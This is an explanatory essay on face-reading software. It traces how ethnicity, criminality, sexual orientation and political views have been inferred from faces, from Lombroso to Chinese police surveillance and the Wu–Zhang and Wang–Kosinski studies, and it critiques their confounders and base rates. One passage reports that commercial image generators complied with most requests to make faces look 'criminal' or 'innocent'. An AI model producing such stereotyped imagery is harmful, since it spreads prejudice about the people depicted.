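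In *Monitoring the Frontier* (2026), Kondi found that police bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and that Hikvision and Uniview remained major manufacturers despite American sanctions. According to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), Kondi searched 346,298 procurement records for terms common in Chinese policing, one of which was "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". The phrase suggests that officials still want this function, but does not show how many have bought it.

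Police can also single out a minority by its language. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian think tank ASPI, describes language models used to monitor public opinion in minority languages. China's law on "ethnic unity", which took effect in 2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (2026), Lopez and Ottinger expect AI to help enforce the law.

Global Times' *China mulls first nationwide comprehensive guidelines for use of facial recognition technology* describes a 2023 Chinese draft that would have barred organisations from using the technology to analyse race or ethnicity, except with consent, in emergencies, or for national security and public safety. The security exception would have covered most police use, and the European Union's ban has a police exception too. The final rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the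 Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), dropped the clause. They also define facial recognition as technology that distinguishes an individual's identity, so they may not cover a program that labels a face as Uyghur without identifying the person.

### Scale, secrecy and appeal

Risley's assistants had to hold calipers to each nose, and a German examiner had to compare more than a hundred traits, but a camera can check everyone who walks past. Most of the cost is in the network of cameras and computers, and once a police force has paid for that, adding an ethnic label to each face costs little. Healy describes a $686 million surveillance project in Yarkant, a Xinjiang county of 850,000 people, which works out at $807 per resident.

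The older systems were also easier to notice. A Rwandan could read the entry in his own booklet, and a German family knew that it had to produce baptism certificates. Some people could therefore challenge the label or forge a better one, though often at great risk. A person who walks past a camera in Suqian may never learn that software has labelled her, which makes the label hard to challenge. The 2025 rules let anyone complain about unlawful use of facial recognition, but the police are among the authorities that supervise its use.

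In Xinjiang, police often don't need to guess ethnicity from a face because their records already contain it. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes how an alarm sounded in 2019 when Vera Zhou, a student from a Muslim minority, scanned her identity card and looked into the camera at a shopping-centre checkpoint. She usually avoided the scan by pretending to have forgotten her card and acting like a wealthy Han student. Face analysis is most useful to police where they have no reason to stop someone and ask for a card.

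### When accurate labels do more harm

Phrenologists harmed people by making false claims about them. Software that labels people as Uyghur can also be wrong. Police may stop a Han man because of his features, or a filter may remove a harmless video because of who appears in it. Better software would reduce such mistakes. But police may also detain a Uyghur because the software labeled her correctly, and better software would make that more likely.

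Suppose a town has 1,000 people, and the police want to detain the 100 who belong to a minority. Software that correctly classifies 70% of each group finds 70 of the 100 and wrongly flags 270 of the other 900. A new version that correctly classifies 99% of each group finds 99 and wrongly flags 9, so total errors, including missed members of the minority, fall from 300 to 10. Far fewer members of the majority have to explain themselves to the police, but the police detain 29 more members of the minority.

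A disparity audit could make this worse. If auditors found that the software missed Uyghur women more often than Uyghur men, the obvious correction would lead the police to detain more women. The software might also pass a validity audit, because a program can correctly predict the ethnic label in someone's records even though races are not natural types. Here, how the police use the label matters more than how accurate it is.

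Errors do not reliably protect people either. A falsified identity card could save a Tutsi at a roadblock in 1994, but the killers knew that cards could be false, so they also judged people by their looks and by what neighbours said about them. They killed some Hutu whom they mistook for Tutsi.

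## Criminality read from faces, from Lombroso to a 2016 classifier

Cesare Lombroso (1835–1909), an Italian physician who worked in asylums and prisons, looked for bodily signs of an inborn tendency to commit crimes. No record contained this trait, so he could not check his judgments against official records, as police can when they label someone as Uyghur.

### Lombroso's born criminal

In *Criminal Man* (1876), Lombroso argued that many offenders were throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution, with the instincts and bodies of savages. He said the idea came to him around 1870 while he was examining the skull of Giuseppe Villella, a thief from southern Italy. The skull had a hollow at the back that Lombroso associated with lower animals.

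According to Undark's *Facing Facts*, the marks Lombroso looked for included a sloping forehead, an asymmetrical face, a heavy jaw, large protruding ears and long arms. He also counted tattoos and criminal slang, although people pick these up from the company they keep.

In later editions Lombroso gave more weight to causes such as poverty and drink, and reduced his estimate of born criminals to about a third of offenders. This made his theory more reasonable but also harder to test, because a thief with an ordinary face could belong to the other two thirds, and an honest man with several marks might not have offended yet.

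Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) note in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that critics eventually discredited Lombroso's research because it lacked valid control groups, meaning similar people who had not committed crimes. Lombroso did compare prisoners with soldiers, but armies reject recruits who are visibly unhealthy. If 30% of the poor men in a district have asymmetrical faces, whether or not they steal, and army doctors turn most of these men away, the local prison will hold a larger share of men with asymmetrical faces than the local barracks, even though asymmetry has nothing to do with crime. A better control group would be law-abiding men from the same streets.

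At a congress in Paris in 1889, criminologists set up a commission to compare at least 100 criminals with 100 honest people, but the commission never made the comparison.

### Goring's 3,000 convicts

Charles Goring (1870–1919), a medical officer in English prisons, published a much larger comparison in *The English Convict* (1913). He analysed measurements of about 3,000 convicts, most of them repeat offenders, with help from the laboratory of Karl Pearson, who had edited Alice Lee's paper on skulls.

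Goring first compared the convicts with one another. If Lombroso was right that each kind of criminal had his own bodily marks, burglars should have looked different from forgers. Most of the differences shrank or disappeared when Goring allowed for factors such as age and height.

Goring then compared convicts with students, soldiers and hospital patients, and found that their heads were much alike. He remarked that head measurements better predicted whether an undergraduate was at an English or a Scottish university than whether he would become a professor or a convict. He concluded that "there is no such thing as a physical criminal type".

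Goring's comparison groups were not ideal either, since students were richer than convicts and soldiers had passed a medical examination. But both differences should have made the convicts look more abnormal, so Goring's failure to find Lombroso's marks is stronger evidence against them.

Goring did find that convicts were an inch or two shorter than other men and a few pounds lighter, except for those convicted of fraud. He also judged them less intelligent, relying largely on his own impressions, and thought that inherited mental weakness caused far more crime than poverty did. He refuted Lombroso's list of marks but still believed in an inborn tendency to crime. He studied only men whom the courts had sentenced, so his results are weak evidence about offenders who were never caught.

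His results are also consistent with a weaker claim than Lombroso's. Even if there is no criminal type, convicts might differ slightly from other people in many features, and a computer might be able to combine these small differences.

### Wu and Zhang's 1,856 photographs

In November 2016 two engineers, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, posted a paper online reporting that a computer could infer criminality from faces. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints the paper with a reply to their critics. They write that they had expected machine learning to refute physiognomy.

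They collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55 who had no facial hair or visible scars. They labelled 1,126 men, whose pictures they took from the internet, "non-criminals" and the other 730 "criminals". Police had published the photographs of 330 men in the second group as wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the remaining 400 pictures under a confidentiality agreement.

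Some of Wu and Zhang's numbers are inconsistent. They count 235 violent and 536 non-violent criminals, which adds up to 771 instead of the 730 in their sample. They also describe nearly half of the men as convicted criminals, although criminals made up only 39% of the sample. The share matters for judging accuracy, because a program that labelled everyone "non-criminal" would have been right 61% of the time.

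Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, converted it to grey, evened out the brightness and shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels. They then trained four kinds of classifier. Three used features the researchers had chosen, such as the positions of the eye corners, mouth corners and nose tip. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and converts the total into a probability. The nearest-neighbour method gives a new face the most common label among the training faces most like it. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. The fourth classifier, a convolutional neural network, learned its own features from the pixels.

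For each test, they divided the photographs into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing. The neural network did best, with an accuracy of 89.51% and an AUC of 0.954. Logistic regression had the lowest AUC, 0.867.

Wu and Zhang also looked for the parts of the face that best separated the two groups. They reported three measurements, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

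| Measurement | Average, "criminals" | Average, "non-criminals" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the upper lip | 0.5809 | 0.4855 | 20% higher |
| Distance between the inner corners of the eyes | 0.3887 | 0.4118 | 6% lower |
| Angle from the nose tip to the corners of the mouth | 0.2955 | 0.3860 | 23% lower |

In their text, Wu and Zhang appear to have swapped the percentages for the lip and the mouth angle. The percentages are also hard to interpret because they are based on rescaled measurements. For example, if the distance between the eyes ranged from 25 to 45 millimetres in the sample, the 6% difference would be less than half a millimetre.

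The two groups' measurements also overlapped heavily. If they follow bell curves with the averages and variances that Wu and Zhang report, a randomly chosen man from the criminal group has a smaller mouth angle than one from the other group about 70% of the time, and closer-set eyes only about 55% of the time.

Wu and Zhang's average criminal and average non-criminal looked almost identical, the same problem Galton had with his composites of convicts. They concluded that criminals' faces vary more than other people's and fall into four subtypes. They then asked 50 students which composites looked like criminals. They reported that the answers agreed with the computer's grouping, but this agreement shows only that the composites fit a stereotype.

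### Cameras, smiles and collars

Every "criminal" photograph came from the police and every "non-criminal" one from the internet. Bowyer and colleagues object that a classifier could therefore have used any consistent difference between the two sources, including differences unrelated to faces.

Wu and Zhang had tried to rule this out by retraining the classifiers with randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to 48%. This is good evidence that the classifiers had not just memorised the sample, but it does not rule out a confounder. In the earlier example of smokers photographed outdoors, random labels would also have reduced accuracy to about 50%, because outdoor pictures would no longer have correlated with the label "smoker".

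In a more relevant test, they added random noise to the pictures to hide any traces left by particular cameras, and the neural network's accuracy fell from 89.51% to 76.88%. The classifiers that used only the positions of facial features lost less accuracy. The support vector machine's, for instance, fell from 82.99% to 79.31%. Camera traces are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

Facial expression could explain much of the rest. Undark reports that the biologist Carl Bergstrom and his colleague Jevin West thought the program might be detecting small differences in expression. A slight smile pulls the corners of the mouth apart and flattens the upper lip, which increases the mouth angle and reduces the lip's curvature. The "non-criminals" differed from the "criminals" in both ways. Wu and Zhang reply that they excluded obvious smiles but concede that they did not control for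 faint expressions. They add that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in the non-criminal composites, only somewhat more relaxed faces.

This difference would not be surprising, because most of the non-criminal photographs came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, which want their staff to look friendly. The criminals' pictures were ordinary government identity portraits.

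Critics also noticed that only some of the men in the paper's sample pictures wore white collars. Wu and Zhang reply that they cropped the pictures before training. This mostly answers the point about clothing, but they admit that the collars revealed a larger problem with social class. About half of the non-criminals had university degrees, and the researchers had no information about the criminals' class. They suspect that the classifiers would have done worse if they could have controlled for it. If poorer men have more worn or tense faces, a program could partly separate the two groups by detecting poverty.

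### Conviction is not the same as crime

The labels would have been unreliable even with identical cameras and expressions. The 330 wanted men were suspects, and the paper does not show that a court had convicted them. Some of the "non-criminals" may have committed crimes that the police never discovered. Wu and Zhang concede that treating convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight".

The labels could also contain the bias that the researchers hoped to avoid. They wrote that a computer, unlike a human judge, has no "subjective baggages". But Jaeger and colleagues noted that people rely on facial impressions when they sentence defendants. If courts convict men with stern faces more readily, a program trained on convictions will learn to associate stern faces with crime.

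Bowyer and colleagues go further and argue that no program could detect criminality from a face. They imagine photographs of one person taken before he thinks of a crime, after he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. His face does not change distinctively at any of these points, so it is unclear which pictures a developer should label "criminal". Laws also change without altering anyone's face, as when American states legalised marijuana at different times.

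This is a strong argument against a general criminality detector, but it does not rule out a correlation between faces and crime. For example, men commit more crimes than women, so a program that only recognised sex would do somewhat better than chance in a mixed population. Bowyer and colleagues cite one study that took all its photographs from the same source, in which people did slightly better than chance at judging who had been convicted. One possible reason is that faces influence who gets convicted.

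Bowyer and colleagues suggest that anyone who still wants to test the idea compare pairs of identical twins in which only one has a criminal record. This would remove many confounders, but it couldn't support Lombroso, because identical twins inherit the same face. Any difference a program found between them would have to come from their later lives.

### The authors' reply and the base rate

Wu and Zhang reply that they only wanted to know if a machine could learn to form first impressions as people do. This does not fit their experiment well, because they would have needed to label the photographs with strangers' opinions of the men, and they used criminal status instead. They also claimed in the original paper that their results "empirically establish the validity" of inferring criminality from faces.

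Other parts of the reply are stronger. Wu and Zhang say they never proposed their method for police use and strongly oppose any practical use of it. They also point out that some journalists ignored the base rate.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 people are offenders, and the test is right 89.51% of the time for offenders and non-offenders alike.

| | Offenders | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
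| Flagged | 895 | 10,385 | 11,280 |
| Not flagged | 105 | 88,615 | 88,720 |

Only 895 of the 11,280 people flagged are offenders, or about 8%.

Wu and Zhang's own calculation gives an even lower figure. They assume that 0.36% of people are criminals and that the test flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. The chance that a flagged person is a criminal is then:

(0.89 × 0.0036) ÷ (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) = 4.39%

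With the same error rates, about 89% of the men flagged in the study's own sample would belong to the criminal group. The percentage differs because that group made up 39% of the sample.

Wu and Zhang hoped that 4.39% would reassure their critics. It does show that journalists who wrote about a 90% chance of criminality were wrong. But it also means that the classifier would flag about 22 innocent people for every criminal. Even that ratio assumes that the classifier would work as well on strangers in the street as on the researchers' photographs, and the confounders give good reason to doubt that.

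### A 97% claim and its retraction

In 2020 the *Journal of Big Data* published a paper by Mahdi Hashemi and Margeret Hall, who cited Lombroso as their inspiration. They reported that a neural network could separate 5,000 criminal faces from 5,000 non-criminal ones with 97% accuracy.

Hashemi and Hall's design was weaker than Wu and Zhang's. Bowyer and colleagues point out that all the criminal images were scans of printed American police mugshots, while the others were photographs of live people from five research collections. The mugshots were originally grey, while the researchers had converted the others from colour, and the two groups came in different file formats. American police take mugshots at arrest, so the criminal images include people who were never convicted. Hashemi and Hall acknowledged that differences between the photographs "might have slightly contributed" to the result.

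Bowyer and colleagues showed how large that contribution could be. They took 1,721 images from the same mugshot database and 1,721 from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection widely used in face-recognition research. They trained a simple classifier on 60% of the images, and it correctly sorted 95.86% of the rest. It then labelled 63% of the people in 689 photographs from a third collection as criminals, although the researchers expected almost nobody in that collection to have a criminal conviction.

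This experiment shows that a high score on such data is not evidence of a link between faces and crime, though it does not prove that Hashemi and Hall's network ignored faces. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that journals reject any paper in which the images for each label come entirely from a different source. This rule would also have excluded Wu and Zhang's paper.

Hashemi and Hall (2020) withdrew the paper in *Retraction Note* because they had not sought approval from their ethics committee before using people's biometric data. They did not mention the confounded photographs, so another team could obtain ethical approval and repeat that mistake while still complying with the retraction.

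### The Harrisburg announcement

In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that could supposedly tell from a photograph if someone was a criminal, "with 80 percent accuracy and with no racial bias". Unlike Wu and Zhang, its developers, one of them a former New York police officer, wanted people to use it. Biometric Update's *Biometric software that allegedly predicts criminals based on their face* reports that they hoped to produce tools for the police and the military and were looking for "strategic partners". Critics included people who worked in biometrics, and the university took the announcement down.

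The university had said that the publisher Springer would include the research in a book series. In an open letter dated 22 June, the Coalition for Critical Technology urged Springer not to publish it. The letter had about 1,700 signatories, according to Legal IT Insider's *Heavyweight AI research group says using biometric data to predict criminality*. The signatories asked Springer to explain how it had evaluated the paper and to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. They also asked all publishers to refuse similar studies.

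The signatories argued that American courts and police treat people of colour more harshly than white people in similar situations, which distorts the data. This is a good objection to the claim of "no racial bias", because a program could predict arrests equally well for Black and white people and still reproduce a bias in whom the police arrest. The signatories also argued that no system could identify criminality without racial bias, because the category itself is biased. That argument applies less well to Wu and Zhang's study, which included only Chinese men, although its labels were unreliable for other reasons.

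Springer announced on 23 June that it would not publish the paper. VentureBeat's *Letter decrying predictive criminality AI research paper passes 1000 signatures* quotes the company's later statement that it had never accepted the paper. According to Springer, the series editor decided on 16 June to reject it, six days before the letter's date, and told the authors on 22 June. If so, the letter did not cause the rejection, though the criticism in May may have influenced it. Springer kept the reviews confidential, so other researchers could not learn whether reviewers had found faults in the method.

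### Companies and image generators

Publishers have little control over companies that do not need to publish. In 2017 Undark described Faception, an Israeli company that advertised software for spotting terrorists and paedophiles by their faces. Its chief executive would not say what data the software was trained on. He supplied several studies on faces and personality, but none directly addressed the company's claims. Jonathan Frankle, then a doctoral student at MIT, told Undark that he would rather academics did such research openly than have a company sell it to the police. Critics could find the faults in Wu and Zhang's sample because the research was open, but outsiders could not examine Faception's data. The European Union has since banned some forms of crime prediction.

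Research has found the same stereotypes in image generators. In October 2026 Datta and colleagues reported that models from Google and OpenAI complied with more than 97% of requests to make AI-generated faces look as if they belonged to people with or without a criminal record. One version of the request told the models not to produce anything like a mugshot. Classifiers could still tell the "criminal" and "innocent" pictures apart with 71% to 87% accuracy. Like the students' judgments of Wu and Zhang's composites, the pictures reflected an idea of what a criminal looks like rather than any information about what anyone had done.

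## Sexual orientation read from faces and the charge of pseudoscience

Wu and Zhang relied on the police to identify criminals. Researchers who study sexual orientation can use what people say about themselves, which is usually a much better label. In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a program could distinguish gay from straight people by their photographs, and critics soon called the research pseudoscience.

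Since then, people debating this research have often conflated three claims: that a program can predict sexual orientation from photographs, that it does so from the fixed structure of the face, and that biology explains the connection. The evidence is fairly good for the first claim, weak for the second, and weaker still for the third.

### The dating-site photographs

*Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) used 35,326 photographs from public profiles on an American dating website. Everyone in the sample was white, and about half were gay. The researchers took each person's orientation from their profile and left out bisexual people.

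Wang and Kosinski cropped each photograph to the face and ran it through VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities. VGG-Face turns a face into 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski condensed these to 500 and used logistic regression to convert them into a probability that the person was gay. They always tested the regression model on people whose photographs they had not used to train it.

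With one photograph per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photographs per person, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83, probably because one odd expression or bad angle matters less among five pictures. Human judges scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

Earlier research on how well people judge sexual orientation from faces, which Leuner (2018) reviews in *A Replication Study*, had mixed results. In one experiment people did better than chance after seeing a man's face for a twentieth of a second, but in a 2015 study of dating photographs they did not. The program also had an advantage over people in the comparison, because it had learned from thousands of labelled faces and few people ever get that kind of practice.

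### Why 0.91 is not 91% of the population

An AUC of 0.91 means that, given one gay man and one straight man, the program would correctly pick out the gay man 91% of the time. It does not mean that the program could correctly label 91% of the men in a crowd. Wang and Kosinski also tested it on a sample with about equal numbers of gay and straight people, unlike the general population.

Kosinski and Wang work through a more realistic case in *Author Note*, a reply to critics that they last updated in March 2022. They assume that 70 of 1,000 men are gay and that the program has five photographs of each man. The table shows how many of the highest-scoring men would be gay.

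| Men with the highest scores | Gay | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 |

A random choice of 100 men would include about 7 gay men, so the program does far better than chance. But it would be wrong about more than half of the 100 men it picked, and it would miss 23 of the 70 gay men. It would do worse with a single photograph of each man. An AUC of 0.81 implies that about 30 of the top 100 would be gay, if the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width.

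Kosinski and Wang compare their program's accuracy with that of mammograms, which they put at 85%. The comparison leaves out follow-up testing. A doctor who sees something suspicious on a mammogram can order a biopsy, but no further test could show that the program had wrongly labelled a man gay.

In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) object that such studies treat sexual orientation as if it existed apart from its social context. According to Leuner, they also criticise the division into gay and straight, and suggest that a program should be able to return "unsure". This would reduce the number of wrong labels, but only by leaving many people unlabelled.

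### Glasses, make-up and the height of the camera

Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces that the program rated most likely to be gay or straight. In these averages, gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, and lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. The researchers concluded that gay people's faces tend to be less typical of their sex.

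In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell looked at the same average faces and noticed more superficial differences. The average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, while the average lesbian did not. The gay and lesbian averages both showed traces of glasses. To find out whether these differences reflected real habits, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 questions about their appearance and way of life.

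According to Leuner's summary, the answers matched the pictures. Straight women were more likely than lesbians to wear make-up. Gay men and lesbians were more likely than straight people to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them. Straight men more often had beards, except at around 40, and more often worked outdoors, which might explain why their faces looked darker. Answers to eight yes-or-no questions distinguished lesbians from straight women with an AUC of 0.70, almost the same as Wang and Kosinski's program achieved from one photograph.

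Unlike glasses and eyeshadow, the position of the camera can explain a difference in the shape of the jaw. A camera held low makes the chin look bigger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, which are the features that Wang and Kosinski found in straight men and lesbians. The nostrils were also easier to see in the average faces of both groups, which suggested to the critics that gay men and straight women more often took their pictures from above.

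Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming differs, and note that lesbians and straight men more often wore baseball caps, which left a shadow on the average forehead. But they reply that the outline of the face alone gave an AUC above 0.70 for men and above 0.60 for women. This answers the objection about glasses and make-up but not the one about camera angle, because a low camera changes the outline too.

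### Leuner's replication

John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the study with 20,910 dating-site photographs of people from many countries. He built one program like Wang and Kosinski's and a second that used only the positions of 83 points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes. For a third, he blurred each picture into a grid of 25 coloured squares, too coarse to show a nose or a jaw. The table gives the AUCs.

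| What the program received | Men, one photo | Women, one photo | Men, three photos | Women, three photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, through VGG-Face | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Positions of 83 points | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

The coloured squares worked about as well as the 83 points. A program can therefore get much of its accuracy from just brightness and colour, which depend on lighting, make-up and the camera as well as on skin.

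Leuner's sample had a serious flaw, though. All his photographs of straight people came from one general dating site, while about nine in ten of the photographs he downloaded of gay people came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for lesbians. As Leuner himself notes, a program could learn to recognise the site if each one compresses pictures differently. Bowyer and colleagues found the same problem with mugshots. It makes Leuner's replication weaker evidence than its AUCs suggest. Wang and Kosinski avoided the problem by taking their gay and straight photographs from the same site.

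He also tested some of the critics' explanations. The AUC for one photograph barely changed when he made beards equally common among gay and straight men, or when he did the same with glasses. Neither beards nor glasses alone can explain the result, although he did not control for both at once.

Leuner found that head angle was only weakly related to sexual orientation. The largest correlation was 0.16, for men tilting their heads sideways, and the correlation for tilting up or down was 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. This counts against the camera-angle explanation. But Leuner had discarded pictures with the head tipped more than 10 degrees up or down, so he could not have seen the full effect.

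In another test, Agüera y Arcas and his two colleagues each supplied a pair of self-portraits, one posed to look stereotypically straight and one stereotypically gay. Each of Leuner's three programs gave the same label to both pictures of each person. Leuner puts the odds of this by chance at 1 in 512, but his calculation treats each label as an independent coin toss. VGG-Face was designed to produce similar numbers for different pictures of the same person, so the labels would be expected to match even if they were wrong.

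### Predicting from the edge of the picture

A second replication tested how little of a photograph a program needs. Dawei Wang's doctoral dissertation at Northwestern University, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), describes an experiment with 31,762 photographs of white Americans from a dating site. Wang, who is not the Yilun Wang of the original study, also published the research as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022).

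With whole pictures, the average AUC was 0.66 for men and 0.70 for women. Dawei Wang then covered the middle of every picture with a rectangle, trained the program again, and repeated this with larger and larger rectangles. The program still did better than chance when all that remained was a thin border that made up 3.3% of the picture and showed no face. It also did so when he averaged each picture into a single coloured dot.

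Gay men's pictures were brighter than straight men's, and lesbians' pictures were darker than straight women's. The differences were about the same in the background as in the face. Wang and Kosinski had noticed that gay men's faces were lighter, and the simplest explanation is that their whole photographs were lighter. Perhaps gay men took more of their photographs in well-lit places or used different filters.

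Kosinski and Wang had argued that VGG-Face protected them against this kind of error because it was trained to recognise the same person in different pictures, and so should concentrate on features that stay the same. Dawei Wang's results show why this training is not enough. A border guard who can recognise a traveller with or without a hat still sees the hat. Similarly, a network that copes well with changes in lighting may still pass on information about the lighting, which a second program can use.

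The experiment shows that the border of a picture contains some information about orientation, but it doesn't show that a program given the whole picture relies mainly on the border. Kosinski and Wang say their own checks showed that their program focused on the face. Dawei Wang thinks that both facial structure and presentation probably contribute, but that dating photographs are "not fit to answer morphological related questions". He recommends standardised photographs taken in a laboratory.

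### Political views from laboratory photographs

Kosinski has since done this for political views. In 2021 he reported that a program could distinguish liberals from conservatives by their profile pictures with an AUC above 0.70. That study left open the same questions about beards, smiles and backgrounds. For *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2024), he and his colleagues photographed 591 people in a laboratory, controlling their expression, head position and how they presented themselves. They also removed the part of each person's political score that age, gender and ethnicity could predict.

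The program's predictions still correlated with political orientation, at 0.22. This is good evidence that something in a neutral face is related to politics, but the relation is weak, accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's views. If both measures follow bell curves, the program would correctly pick the more conservative of two random people about 57% of the time. For 3,401 politicians in ordinary photographs, the correlation was about 0.13, which would make the program right about 54% of the time.

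With lighting and poses controlled in the laboratory, human judges did almost as well as the program, with a correlation of 0.21. The 2018 study had found a large gap between people and machines. The two studies predicted different traits, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the smaller gap is what one would expect if much of a program's advantage comes from details of a photograph that people overlook.

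Conservatives tended to have larger lower faces. This could reflect bone structure, but weight also changes the lower face, and weight depends partly on how and where people live. Even a carefully controlled photograph can't show how much each contributes.

### What the evidence supports

Programs can predict stated sexual orientation from dating photographs better than chance. Leuner and Dawei Wang each confirmed this with their own sets of photographs, and Kosinski and Yilun Wang say their program did about as well on Facebook pictures. Accuracy depends on the sample. Kosinski and Yilun Wang's program was more accurate for men, while Leuner's was more accurate for women.

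A question about the original data remains unresolved. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman published a complaint from an anonymous psychologist whose collaborator had reanalysed the files that Wang and Kosinski shared. After reshuffling the data and applying the published selection procedure, the collaborator got AUCs below 0.57. In 5 million reshuffles, the number of gay men selected never fell as low as the 3,947 reported in the published paper.

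Wang and Kosinski had added a little random noise to the shared data to protect privacy and warned that results might differ slightly, but this difference is large. A mistake in the reanalysis could also have produced it, for instance if the reshuffling separated faces from their labels. Gelman had not checked the code himself. If the complaint is right, the figures of 0.81 and 0.71 are unreliable, but Dawei Wang's replication would still support less accurate prediction.

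The evidence that programs use the fixed structure of the face is much weaker. Wang and Kosinski relied on the outline of the face, which was one of their best predictors, but it was one of the worst in Leuner's data, where the eyes were the best. If gay and straight people had different jaws, the jaw should have been useful in both samples, although Leuner's was more varied in race and nationality. Nobody has ruled out a small structural difference, and the laboratory study of political views makes one more plausible. Showing it would require similar laboratory photographs of gay and straight people.

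Wang and Kosinski explained their result with the prenatal hormone theory. According to this theory, gay men were exposed before birth to too little of certain hormones that affect both the face and later attraction, and lesbians to too much. The theory therefore predicts that gay people's faces will be less typical of their sex. To test this, they used a program trained to distinguish men from women, which rated gay men's faces as more feminine than straight men's and lesbians' faces as more masculine than straight women's.

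But a program that separates men from women in ordinary photographs can also learn from beards, make-up and smiles. It would rate a clean-shaven man as more feminine than the same man with a beard. Wang and Kosinski did not measure anyone's hormones before or after birth, so they had no direct evidence about the cause.

Their position on the hormone theory has shifted. Andrews and colleagues quote an early version of the paper in which the results "provide strong support" for the theory. The later note says the study "is not about sexual orientation or its origins" and that agreement with the theory does not prove it. Yet the note also uses the theory as evidence that the program detects real facial differences, which is circular unless there is separate evidence for either claim. The note also lists other ways faces and traits could become linked. People's characters can change how they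 look, and their looks can change how others treat them and so affect their characters.

### Whether "pseudoscience" is the right word

In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) propose the name "physiognomic AI" for all software that uses people's physical or behavioural characteristics to infer or rank such things as their character, abilities, protected status and future. They call such systems "snake oil at best" and no better at prediction than random number generators. They want American lawmakers to ban them, or at least to treat them as unfair and deceptive under consumer law.

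Their description fits some products well, but not the evidence on sexual orientation. Even the lower AUCs that Dawei Wang found for whole pictures are well above chance. Their definition is also very broad, and because it includes inferring "body composition", it would seem to cover a medical program that estimates body fat from a photograph. Such a program could be accurate and useful, and a doctor could check its estimates with a scan. A law might still reasonably cover a broad class of systems, but the argument for including each kind can't be that all of them are useless.

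Andrews and colleagues make a more careful argument. They accept that the programs found real patterns that held up in new photographs, but they dispute the explanation. Almost any collection of photographs contains patterns, some from the world and some from how researchers collected and labelled the pictures. Researchers who find a pattern therefore still have to rule out other explanations. Andrews and colleagues think the face-reading researchers skipped this step because they assumed that a computer could find the truth in data without a theory.

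Andrews and colleagues give the example of a 2020 study that claimed to identify autism, drug addiction and criminality from faces with 89.5% accuracy. The study does not explain how the pictures were labelled, and Andrews and colleagues think the labels came from search-engine results. All the sample pictures labelled "autism" appeared to show people with chromosomal disorders such as Down syndrome. Autism has no known facial signs, according to Andrews and colleagues, so the program had probably learned to recognise a different condition.

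Wang and Kosinski's study was much better than phrenology. They had meaningful labels, took their gay and straight photographs from one site, tested the program on new people and shared data that others could criticise. Phrenologists did none of this when they matched bumps to character. Leuner and Dawei Wang tested the study, so it isn't pseudoscience if the word means research that nobody can test. The word fits better as a criticism of how Wang and Kosinski used hormones to explain a correlation.

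The AI researcher Kate Crawford called Wu and Zhang's paper on criminality "literal phrenology" when it appeared, but some critics of face reading have doubts about the comparison. Stark and Hutson quote the philosopher Catherine Stinson, who argued in 2020 that critics would be more effective if they explained what was wrong with such research instead of "simply throwing the name around as an insult". They also quote the historian Courtney Thompson, who worries that dismissing phrenology as pseudoscience turns its believers into a joke and hides the harm they did.

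Stinson's advice is sensible, because calling the program phrenology can lead critics to attack the wrong claim. Readers who hear that label will expect the program to fail, and when they learn that it works better than chance, they may decide the critics were wrong. The more useful criticism is that its success may have little to do with bone structure.

Physiognomy is the closer comparison, and Kosinski and Wang partly accept it. They call the old physiognomists unscientific and racist, but say modern research supports their main claim that faces show character to some extent. Whether it does depends on what counts as a face. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century critic quoted by Andrews and colleagues, defined physiognomy as reading the mind from the form of the body, excluding passing signs of emotion. By that definition, finding that gay men more often wear glasses or post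 brighter photographs does not support physiognomy.

Lichtenberg also made fun of the idea that features and character must share a cause. If a flat nose meant that a man enjoyed other people's misfortunes, he asked, would pressing someone's nose flat make him enjoy them too? The hormone theory is a better answer than the physiognomists had, since it at least proposes a common cause. It still needs evidence that the faces differ in the way it predicts.

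### Flawed and dangerous at the same time

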